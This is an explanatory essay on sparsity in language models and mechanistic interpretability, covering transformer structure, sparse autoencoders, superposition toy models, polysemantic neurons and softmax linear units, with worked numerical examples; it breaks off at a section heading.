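# Sparsity as a route to more interpretable and editable language models

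## What does sparsity mean in a language model, and why might it help?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and on activations, the intermediate numbers it computes from the weights and each piece of text. Almost all the weights in an ordinary, or dense, model are nonzero. A model is sparse if most of its weights are exactly zero or if few of its internal units are active at any moment.

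Engineers have long wanted sparsity because it can save memory and computation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study a network's weights and activations to work out how it produces its outputs, hope that a model with fewer working parts would be easier to understand, and that understanding it would let people correct it without breaking something else. The word "sparse" covers several quite different arrangements, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models.

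### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the running vector for each token as a communication channel, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, then adds its output back to the stream. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each coordinate of the stream is called a residual channel. A small model has hundreds of these channels, and a large one can have tens of thousands.

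Each layer has two halves, and if h is the stream on entry, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Attention moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head uses three weight matrices to compute a query, a key and a value from every token's residual vector. For each token, the head computes scores by taking the dot product of that token's query with its own key and the keys of the tokens before it. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results and writes the sum to that token's stream. If the scores for three tokens are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so most of the information comes from the first token.

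The other half, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward layer), acts on each token separately and computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. The matrix W₁ turns the residual vector into a longer list, typically four times as long. The function σ then acts on each entry separately; ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting entries are the neurons. Each neuron's input weights are therefore one row of W₁, and its output weights are one column of W₂.

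The activation function σ acts on each neuron separately, so it makes sense to ask what a single neuron stands for. The residual stream of a dense model has no such natural units. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream, together with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. If most weights must be exactly zero, such a rotation is generally ruled out because it would make many of those zeros nonzero. This is one reason single residual channels can become meaningful in a model with sparse weights.

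Normalisation layers keep the numbers in a workable range. The usual kind subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so (1, 3) and (10, 30) both become (−1, 1). This removes the vector's overall size, which matters for any method that tries to suppress a signal by shrinking it.

A final matrix turns the residual vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The average over the training text is the pretraining loss, and researchers commonly use it to measure how much performance a model loses when they make it sparse.

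### Four kinds of sparsity

An MLP layer that reads from 1,000 residual channels and has 4,000 neurons has four million entries in its input weight matrix, W₁. Under weight sparsity, most of these entries are zero for every input. If 1 in 1,000 is nonzero, 4,000 weights remain, and each neuron reads from one channel on average instead of 1,000. The sparsest models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reached about this ratio.

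Activation sparsity limits how many neurons are active at once, and can leave all four million weights nonzero. For example, only 40 of the 4,000 neurons might be active on one token, and a different 40 on the next.

Sparse attention sets many of the attention weights between tokens to zero. The 200th token of a text can attend to 200 positions, and ordinary softmax gives all of them a weight above zero. A sparse head might give weight to only three positions and set the other 197 to zero.

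Expert sparsity replaces the single MLP with several, say eight, and adds a small router that sends each token through only two of them. Every weight in all eight may still be nonzero, so Gao and colleagues classify these mixture-of-experts models as weight-dense.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a single incoming connection, of weight 0.5, from a channel that always holds the value 2. The neuron fires on every token even though its weights are as sparse as they could be. Gao and colleagues therefore also imposed a mild activation constraint, which leaves about 1 activation in 4 nonzero. Even together, sparse weights and sparse activations do not make the residual stream sparse. They limit what each unit reads and writes, but many small writes can still add up to a vector with no zeros.

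### Counting zeros and producing them

The L0 norm of a vector or matrix is the number of its nonzero entries, and the L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. For (3, 0, −1, 0), the L0 norm is 2 and the L1 norm is 4. Sparsity means a small L0 norm, but gradient descent, the usual training procedure, cannot lower it directly. Gradient descent moves each number a little in whichever direction improves the objective, and moving a 3 to 2.9 doesn't change how many entries are nonzero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, gives this as the reason the standard methods penalise the L1 norm instead.

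A one-number example shows what the L1 penalty does. Suppose that training would set some number w to the value a if nobody interfered. With a penalty of strength 0.3, training now minimises

(w − a)²/2 + 0.3|w|.

For positive w, the slope of this expression is w − a + 0.3, which is zero at w = a − 0.3. If a = 1.0, the minimum is at w = 0.7. If a = 0.2, the formula gives w = −0.1, but it only applies to positive w. The slope is +0.1 just above zero and −0.5 just below it, so the minimum is at exactly w = 0. A squared penalty, 0.3w²/2, would instead put the two minima at about 0.77 and 0.15, because it shrinks every value by the same proportion and so never makes a nonzero value exactly zero.

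The L1 penalty removes small values, but it also shrinks the ones it keeps, so the surviving 1.0 comes out 30 per cent too small. In an interpretability tool, a property can therefore be plainly present in the input and still register weakly. TopK avoids this shrinkage by keeping the K largest values unchanged and setting the rest to zero. With K = 1, the pair (1.0, 0.2) becomes (1.0, 0). When applied to weights, TopK ranks them by magnitude and ignores their sign. However, it keeps a fixed number of values regardless of their size. With K = 1, it removes the large second value from (0.9, 0.8) but keeps the trivial first value in (0.05, 0.01), which the L1 penalty would have removed. One variant that Barez and colleagues describe shares the budget across a batch of inputs, so that a complicated input can use more active units than a simple one.

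Many networks have few exact zeros but many values close to zero, which a count of zeros would miss. Saphra and Lopez (2019), in *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models*, instead measured concentration by dividing a vector's Euclidean length by its L1 norm. The ratio is 1 for (1, 0) and about 0.71 for (1, 1), so higher values mean more concentration. They applied this measure to an LSTM, a recurrent type of network that predates the transformer, and found that frequent input words were associated with more concentrated activations, although the training objective did not explicitly reward this. A dense model can therefore have some sparse structure already, so the question is how much an explicit constraint adds.

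### Features, circuits and ablation

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as the current token being inside a quotation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied image-recognition networks and proposed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions in the space of activations, that is, to weighted combinations of neurons. They acknowledged that this claim was speculative. Barez and colleagues add a causal requirement, that a feature's activation must both predict that a concept is present and affect what the model does with that concept.

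A neuron that represents a single feature is monosemantic, but neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they represent several. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Polysemantic neurons also make connections harder to interpret. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 relations that nobody can consider separately. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap.

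A circuit is the set of units and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. Circuit sizes are hard to compare across papers because researchers define the nodes at very different levels of detail. Some treat whole attention heads and MLP layers as nodes, while Gao and colleagues use single neurons and channels. By their count, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

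To test whether a unit matters for a behaviour, researchers ablate it, which means fixing its activation at a constant and checking whether the behaviour gets worse. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to the unit's average value. The two methods can give different results. Suppose a neuron's activation is usually near 2 and rises to 5 at a quotation mark. Mean ablation holds it near 2, which removes the information about quotation marks but keeps the neuron's usual activation. Zero ablation sets it to a value that the rest of the network may never have received in training, so some of the damage may have nothing to do with quotation marks.

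### Sparse coding before language models

The idea that a few active units make a readable code is much older than the transformer. Barez and colleagues trace it to neuroscience, where Barlow in 1961 and Field in 1994 proposed that brains represent information with sparse, interpretable signals. In 1996 Olshausen and Field broke natural images down into sparse components and found that these resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. The problem they posed has a compact form. Given data h, find a dictionary D and a code z such that

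h ≈ Dz, with the L0 norm of z small.

The dictionary usually has more columns than h has dimensions, so there are many ways to write h, and requiring few nonzero entries narrows the choice. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which Lee and Seung introduced in 1999, is another way to look for readable components, but it does not explicitly require sparsity. It allows only additions, so components cannot cancel one another and each tends to look like a part of the whole.

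Language researchers had the same hope before they had transformers. Saphra and Lopez cite the sparse word embeddings of Murphy and colleagues (2012) and Subramanian and colleagues (2018), which represent each word by a vector with few nonzero entries to make it easier to interpret. They also cite Niculae and Blondel's (2017) sparse attention mechanism, which outperformed dense attention on some tasks.

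The sparse autoencoder applies sparse coding to the activations of a language model. It is a separate small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned features. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an activation x gives a code c = ReLU(Mx + b) and a reconstruction x̂ = Mᵀc, and training minimises

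‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁.

Each row of M is one feature, c records how much of each feature is present, and α sets the strength of the L1 penalty. The residual vector in the small model Pythia-70M has 512 entries, so a dictionary twice that size has 1,024 features. In designs that learn the dictionary separately from the encoder, the network could lower the penalty without setting any entries of c to zero. If it made every entry of c ten times smaller and every dictionary vector ten times longer, the penalty would fall to a tenth and the reconstruction would stay the same. Designers therefore usually fix the length of the dictionary vectors.

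A sparse autoencoder gives a sparse description of a model, but the model itself stays dense. Gao and colleagues object that circuits found this way may partly reflect the chosen description and not only the model's own mechanism. Olah and colleagues had already named two options in 2020: "unfold" a finished network into pure features, or train a network without polysemantic neurons to begin with.

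### Two expectations

Researchers who favour training sparse models expect, first, that such models will be easier to interpret. The case for sparse activations is that when a neuron seldom fires, a person can look through the few occasions when it does for something they have in common. For sparse weights, Gao and colleagues argue that limiting each neuron to reading from or writing to a few channels discourages the model from spreading a concept over many channels or using more neurons for it than it needs. The two arguments support each other because understanding the weights depends on understanding the activations. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) compare weights to a compiled program and activations to its variables, and a line of code makes sense only to someone who knows what the variables stand for.

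*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the expectation to individual weights. In a dense model, one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Most weights in a weight-sparse model are zero, so only the remaining few need to be explained.

Sparsity doesn't guarantee any of these benefits. A neuron with two incoming connections can still combine two unrelated things. If only 2 neurons out of 100 can fire at once, there are 4,950 possible pairs, and training could attach meanings to the pairs and leave the individual neurons as hard to interpret as before. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

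Researchers also expect sparse models to be easier to change. Cunningham and colleagues list "targeted changes" among the things reverse engineering should make possible. Someone can make a temporary change by altering activations while the model runs (steering), or a lasting one by altering the weights (editing). In both cases, the reasoning is that if a behaviour depends on only a few units, one can adjust those units and leave everything else alone.

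This requires more than a small circuit. The units must account for the behaviour and also be of little use to any other behaviour, and a test on one task cannot establish the second condition. A model could therefore be quite readable and still be hard to edit cleanly. Barez and colleagues warn that even locating and causally confirming a mechanism does not automatically give researchers reliable control, partly because other components may compensate for the one they alter.

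## Why do neurons mix concepts, and can a sparsity constraint stop them?

A neuron may respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars because the network has more features to represent than dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, such a network gives its features directions that are almost perpendicular, and a high-dimensional space has room for a great many of those. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, the features interfere with each other. When one feature is present, a reading along another feature's direction is slightly off zero, as though a little of the second feature were present too. If most features are absent most of the time, few of them interfere at once, and a function like ReLU can remove much of the remaining noise.

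*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the idea to research by Arora and colleagues on word embeddings, and connects it with compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wanted an unambiguous case of a trained network doing this, so they used very small networks and artificial data in which they knew every feature in advance.

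### A network with too few dimensions

The input x in their main model is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into a shorter vector h = Wx with m entries, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i, and b is a learned constant. Training minimises the sum over all features of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ weights the error on feature i.

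In one experiment, a network had 5 dimensions in which to store 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all the features were always present, the network gave the five most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the other fifteen. As the features became rarer, the network stored more than five, and the less important features were the first to overlap. A version without the ReLU never stored more than five, however rare the features were.

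To see why neurons mix concepts, suppose a network has to represent two equally important features with a hidden layer that holds a single number, h. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. If the network uses h only for the first feature, it always gets that feature right, and its best guess for the second is the average value, p. The expected squared error is then p(1 − p).

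Alternatively, it could give the features opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and h = x₁ − x₂, and recover them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This works unless both features are present, in which case they cancel, both outputs are 0, and the squared error is 2. That happens with probability p², so the expected error is 2p². This is lower than p(1 − p), the expected error of dedicating the dimension to one feature, whenever p is below 1/3. At p = 0.05, the expected error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.0475 with a dedicated dimension.

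Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse the same pair of features in their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They put the threshold at 1/2 because they fill in 0 for the missing feature instead of its mean. They also show that without the ReLU, the best linear estimate from the shared number leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, whatever the value of p. The two halves add up to p(1 − p), which is exactly the error from dropping one feature, so the whole advantage of sharing comes from the ReLU.

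Sharing also creates weights between features that are unrelated in the data. In the example, WᵀW has two such entries, both −1. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard such weights as a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general, not just on one input, because a reader has to tell them apart from useful connections.

### Sharp changes and shared neurons

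If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, sharing gives a loss of 1.1p² and dropping the second feature gives a loss of 0.1p(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 1/12. W = (1, −1) is better just below that frequency, and W = (1, 0) is better just above it. Elhage and colleagues call this abrupt switch a phase change. They trained ten networks at each of many settings, varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and how often the features were present from always to 1 time in 100. The boundaries in the trained networks were similar to those they had calculated. However, Shi and colleagues cite an exact calculation by Tom McGrath, for a version without b, in which two common and important features can end up pointing the same way, so the network can't distinguish them.

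*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), which studies a simpler quadratic model, suggests that the role of rarity doesn't depend on the ReLU. In that model, many features receive either a whole dimension or nothing, depending on their importance. According to Shi and colleagues, giving a feature part of a dimension is optimal only when its kurtosis, a measure of how much its variation comes from rare large values, is above 3. For a feature that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, the kurtosis is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, which is 1 when p = 0.5 and about 18 when p = 0.05.

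With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features of the ReLU model settled into regular shapes. Over a wide range of feature frequencies, they formed opposite pairs, with each feature taking up half a dimension. Others formed triangles (two-thirds of a dimension per feature), tetrahedra (three-quarters) or pentagons (two-fifths). In a triangle, three directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. If one feature has the value 1, the other two read −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. If all three are equally present, they cancel out, and the input looks the same as one with none of them. Elhage and colleagues thought this geometry might be partly a quirk of the toy model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) revisits the equal-importance case and also describes a partial phase, in which a network has begun to overlap its features but still leaves some out.

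Features that rarely occur together are the best candidates for sharing, because they seldom interfere. In the toy models, features that never appeared together tended to get opposite directions, while features that usually appeared together got perpendicular ones if there was room. This may be why the concepts in a polysemantic neuron so often seem unrelated. Cat faces and the fronts of cars, for example, seldom appear in the same photograph.

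The results so far concern directions, because the individual entries of h, like the residual channels of a dense model, have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which turns the entries into neurons. In a network with 10 features and 5 neurons, each neuron represented one feature when features were common and several when they were rare. At intermediate frequencies, the network contained both kinds of neurons.

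Another experiment trained a network to compute the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 neurons. The absolute value of x is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so separate neurons for each feature would mean two per feature, and 40 neurons would serve only 20 features. When the features were rare enough, the trained network used its neurons for several features at once and represented more features than it had neurons. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activated such a neuron most strongly would think it had a single meaning.

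### Storing features and computing with them

Computing new features takes more width than storing existing ones. Shi and colleagues report a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) on features that are either present or absent, with a fixed limit on how many are present at once. The width a layer needs to store N of these features grows only as log N. A network with fixed depth and numerical precision needs a width that grows at least as fast as √(N log N) if it must be able to compute any chosen list of N pairwise ANDs. Each AND detects whether two particular features are both present. For N = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the two widths are about 9 and 300. The bound applies to a network flexible enough to compute every such list, and a network for one particular task may need much less width.

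Hänni and colleagues (2024) showed how neurons could share this kind of work. In their construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two features in its subset are present. Averaging the outputs of the neurons that read both feature 7 and feature 12 shows whether both are present. Other pairs sometimes activate the same neurons, but the average is still accurate if few features are present at a time. The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

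Shi and colleagues recount a recent dispute over whether training does find them. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. It had a lower loss than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which seemed to show computation in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) attributes this advantage to an artifact of the set-up. The network's fixed random embedding had mixed a little of each feature into the targets for the others, and the advantage disappeared when the experimenters removed this mixing.

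*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) used the task without the mixing and changed the loss instead. Under squared error, the network again handled only half the features. When the loss was the fourth power of the error, each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features. The loss matters because a fourth power penalizes large errors more heavily. For example, an error of 1 on one feature and 0 on another totals 1 under either loss. Errors of 0.75 on both total 1.13 under squared error, which is worse, but only 0.63 under the fourth power, which is better.

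### How far the toy models carry over

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to appear in real models but were much less sure about its geometry. Some later evidence supports them. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) presents a toy model in which strong superposition makes the loss fall in inverse proportion to the model's width. Shi and colleagues report that the study fitted the same kind of curve to openly available language models and found an exponent of 0.91, compared with the toy model's prediction of 1. They add that this match does not establish that interference is the cause.

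Another prediction from the toy models has less support. Training them on adversarial inputs (inputs with small changes designed to cause errors) reduced superposition, but *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that this does not always happen. The effect depended on how demanding the task was relative to the network's size, and adversarial training could increase the number of features on simple tasks.

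A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two features can have perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the features don't interfere with each other. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the mixing in a trained model comes from a shortage of dimensions and how much from other causes.

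### Penalising activations

Superposition is encouraged when features are rare in the data, but designers hope to discourage it by imposing sparsity on the network itself. In toy models, Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition by adding an L1 penalty on the hidden activations, though this raised the loss.

In the two-feature example, let p = 0.05, let the second feature have a tenth of the importance of the first, and keep the nonzero weights at 1 or −1. Without a penalty, the loss is 0.00275 if the features share the hidden unit and 0.00475 if the network drops the second feature, so sharing is better. But sharing also makes the unit active on 9.5 per cent of inputs instead of 5 per cent. With an L1 penalty of strength 0.1, the total loss is 0.01225 for sharing and 0.00975 for dropping the feature, so dropping it is better. The penalty therefore gives the unit a single meaning,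 but the network loses a feature that it could have represented.

In a language model the loss could be severe, because many features are extremely rare. Elhage and colleagues give the example of people with a modest public presence, whose names probably make up less than one in a million tokens. At that frequency, the formulas for two equally important features give a loss about 500,000 times as large with a dedicated dimension as with a shared one. They therefore expected that a language model without superposition was possible but would perform much worse. They thought even a poor one would be valuable for research.

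### Why sparse activations may not be enough

A year later, a team that included several of the same researchers had given up on this approach. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes several attempts to train models with sparse activations, up to the extreme case in which only one neuron is active at a time. Superposition cannot occur in that case because there are no overlapping directions to add together, but the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable. The researchers wrote that "individual neurons can be polysemantic even in the absence of superposition".

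They explain this with a small calculation. Suppose a text is in one of four equally likely contexts, A, B, C or D, each followed by its own token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If it fires only in A, the model predicts A's token perfectly when the neuron is on and has to guess among three tokens when it is off, so the average cross-entropy is 0.75 × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the polysemantic neuron gives a lower cross-entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69.

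Squared error gives a different answer. When the model spreads its guess evenly over k tokens, the squared error is 1 − 1/k. A neuron that fires only in A therefore gives 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5, and one that fires in A and B gives 1/2, which is the same. The contrast grows with the number of contexts:

| Equally likely contexts | Contexts in which the neuron fires | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
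| 4 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1 | 4.55 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 50 | 3.91 | 0.98 |

Under cross-entropy, the loss falls by exactly the amount of information that the neuron's state carries about the context. An on/off neuron carries the most information when it is on half the time, and very little when it is reserved for one rare context. Under squared error, the loss in this example depends only on how many groups the model can distinguish, not on their sizes.

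The same holds with more neurons. Suppose there are six equally likely contexts and three neurons, with exactly one neuron active at a time. Assigning two contexts to each neuron gives a cross-entropy of 0.69. Assigning one context to each of two neurons and the other four to the third gives 0.92. Squared error is again 0.5 either way. Because language models train on cross-entropy, Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes cannot make them fully monosemantic, and turned to sparse autoencoders, which they could train on squared error.

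This argument assumes there are fewer neurons than contexts. With six neurons for six contexts, each context could have its own neuron and the loss would be zero. Real text has far more distinct contexts than any model has neurons, so the assumption is realistic, but we can't infer from the example how much mixing to expect. Bricken and colleagues give no figures for the models with one active neuron. Their conclusion also concerns only complete monosemanticity, and a constraint might still make neurons clearer on average. Researchers have tried to measure this in experiments with softmax linear units and TopK language models.

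The example also doesn't penalize connections. If the evidence for A and B comes from separate inputs, a neuron that detects both needs two incoming weights, while a neuron that detects only A needs one. Limiting the number of weights would therefore discourage some mixing that a limit on activations allows.

### Training towards one meaning per neuron

If two arrangements have the same loss, the training procedure determines which one the network reaches. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, used this to get neurons that respond more selectively to single features, without increasing the loss. They used a fixed random matrix to compress 512 features into 64 numbers, then trained a network to recover the original features, with squared error as the loss. On average, 8 features were present at a time. They scored each neuron by dividing its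 strongest response to any single feature by the sum of its responses to all features, and called it monosemantic if the score was above 0.999.

Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss at different learning rates (the size of the training steps) but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each and 5 had two. The remaining 4 had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

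The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which filter out interference. With a bias of −0.3, a ReLU turns interference of 0.2 into 0 and a signal of 1 into 0.7, which the next layer can scale back up. Jermyn and colleagues therefore tried starting every bias near −1. No neuron fires at that value, so training cannot begin, and they let the biases shrink slowly toward zero until neurons started to fire. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at all the learning rates they tried, and the method worked about as well as penalising activations directly. On a second task, computing absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had lower losses. However, a negative starting bias was no longer enough to produce them reliably.

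These networks had twice as many neurons as features, which no language model is likely to have. The very monosemantic networks still had about 64 highly polysemantic neurons, which mostly adjusted the network's confidence in its output. Extra neurons also require more computation, and the researchers' simple attempts to offset this through sparsity raised the loss substantially. Most importantly, the task used squared error, under which Bricken and colleagues would expect clean solutions to be competitive, so the results are weak evidence of what cross-entropy would favour.

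### Mixing by accident

A neuron can respond to several unrelated features even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues call this "incidental polysemanticity" in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. Because the starting weights are random, one neuron may begin as the best match for two unrelated features, and training can then strengthen both connections.

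In their model, which resembles the ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, an L1 penalty on the hidden activations pushes each feature onto a single neuron. Without the penalty, individual neurons would have no special meaning. For example, if each training step strengthens a feature's weights by half their current size while the penalty subtracts 0.08, a weight of 0.3 gains 0.15 and grows overall, while a weight of 0.1 gains only 0.05 and shrinks towards zero. The feature ends up on the neuron whose weight was largest at the start.

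If two features land on the same neuron with weights of the same sign, they interfere and only one eventually remains. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output can separate the features, and both remain. With m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of landing on the same neuron and a 1/2 chance of having opposite signs. There are about n²/2 pairs among n features, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is roughly n²/(4m). For 256 features, that is 64 when there are 256 neurons and 4 when there are 4,096. Experiments over this range agreed well with the estimate, so adding neurons reduces accidental mixing, but only slowly.

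The training inputs in this model contain only one feature at a time, so two features can share a neuron with opposite signs without interfering with each other. If they sometimes appeared together, they would cancel, and training would tend to separate them. Rare features seldom appear together, though, so that pressure could be weak. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons, like regularisation, can cause accidental mixing.

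Features that do occur together create a different problem for a sparsity constraint. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and both are present at strength 1. Two units of a sparse autoencoder can represent them with activations of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single unit that points midway between them gives the same reconstruction with an activation of about 1.41, so an L1 penalty favours the merged unit for that input. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) develops this reasoning into a general theory, in which frequent co-occurrence makes units polysemantic when an autoencoder must reconstruct its input accurately with limited activity. Squared error removes the incentive that Bricken and colleagues identified, but merging features that often appear together can still reduce the sparsity penalty.

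## What did softmax linear units achieve, and what did they hide?

Before the Anthropic researchers gave up on sparse activations as a way to make language models fully monosemantic, they tried a milder constraint. In *Softmax Linear Units*, published in June 2022, Elhage and colleagues changed one function in the MLP layer and trained language models of up to about 50 billion parameters (learned numbers, most of them weights) with the change. They wanted these models to perform as well as ordinary ones because training a large model already cost millions of dollars, and they doubted that companies would spend millions more to get the same performance with clearer neurons.

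### Making neurons compete

Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU, which is approximately x × sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so GeLU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and shrinks large negative values nearly to zero. It acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over all the neurons in the layer and called the result a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

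SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

Softmax weights always sum to one, so a high weight for one neuron leaves less for the others. If four neurons have the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1), softmax gives each 4 a weight of about 0.476 and each 1 a weight of about 0.024. Multiplying the inputs by these weights gives about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). GeLU would give about (4, 0.85, 4, 0.85), which leaves all four neurons clearly active.

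SoLU also favours signals concentrated on one neuron. It turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature with its own neuron passes through almost intact, while a feature spread over many neurons comes out much weaker. The researchers hoped this would lead training to align features with single neurons.

Sharing a neuron between two features is also awkward because SoLU's output grows faster than its input. Ignoring the division by the softmax total, an input of 1 gives 1 × e¹, or 2.7, and an input of 2 gives 2 × e², or 14.8. If two features each add 1 to a neuron's input, the neuron's response when both are present is 14.8, while two separate responses would add up to only 5.4.

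SoLU only approximates activation sparsity. TopK would have set the two weaker neurons in the first example to exactly zero, but SoLU leaves them at 0.02, and these small values turned out to matter.

### The extra LayerNorm

In early experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The performance penalty was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm, the usual normalisation step, directly after SoLU because they thought it might correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. This removed the penalty.

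*Softmax Linear Units* compared pairs of SoLU and ordinary models with 1 to 64 layers, or about 10 million to 50 billion parameters, and converted each difference in loss into an equivalent difference in model size. A SoLU model with 1 billion parameters would score 2 if it reached the loss of an ordinary model with 2 billion. Every score fell between 0.95 and 1.05, and the largest SoLU model scored 1.01. The losses were between 1.6 and 3, and in most pairs they differed by no more than about 0.01.

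The two kinds of model also did about equally well on seven sets of test tasks. SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and ordinary models at TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, but neither kind had a consistent advantage. The researchers had not tuned the training settings for SoLU, so the comparison may slightly underestimate it. The extra softmax slowed training by less than 1 per cent.

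However, LayerNorm also undoes much of what SoLU does, because it removes any difference in overall size:

| Input | After SoLU | Length | After LayerNorm | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 3.8 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | 0.5 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 |

SoLU makes the concentrated signal about seven times as long as the spread-out one. LayerNorm then makes their lengths equal, because it gives any vector of four numbers a length of 2 unless all four are the same.

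Elhage and colleagues point out a stranger consequence. For any one token, softmax divides all the exponentials by the same total, and LayerNorm cancels any factor that the entries have in common. Therefore

LN(x × softmax(x)) = LN(x × exp(x)),

and a model trained with x × exp(x) would behave in exactly the same way. The division by the total, which produces the neat suppression in the examples, affects only the activations that researchers look at, because they examine the neurons before the LayerNorm. The neurons do still compete afterwards, since one large value raises the standard deviation by which LayerNorm divides them all.

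This led the researchers to suspect that SoLU models contain two tiers of features. Some have their own neurons and dominate whenever they are present. Others are spread over many neurons and have much effect only when no strong single-neuron feature is present. Suppose the second and third of four neurons represent a feature together. When only that feature is present, the input (0, 1, 1, 0) becomes (−1, 1, 1, −1) after SoLU and LayerNorm, so their outputs are 2 higher than the fourth neuron's. If the first neuron's input is 4 instead of 0, the output is about (1.73, −0.57, −0.57, −0.60), and the gap shrinks to 0.03.

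On this account, performance fell when SoLU suppressed the spread-out features and recovered when LayerNorm restored them. Elhage and colleagues called this the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for the superposition hypothesis. But LayerNorm may also have helped by making the models easier to train, which is why they originally added it, and their experiments do not separate the two effects. One way to separate them would be to multiply every SoLU output by the same constant, which would correct the general scale without making weak vectors as long as strong ones.

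### Judging a neuron in two minutes

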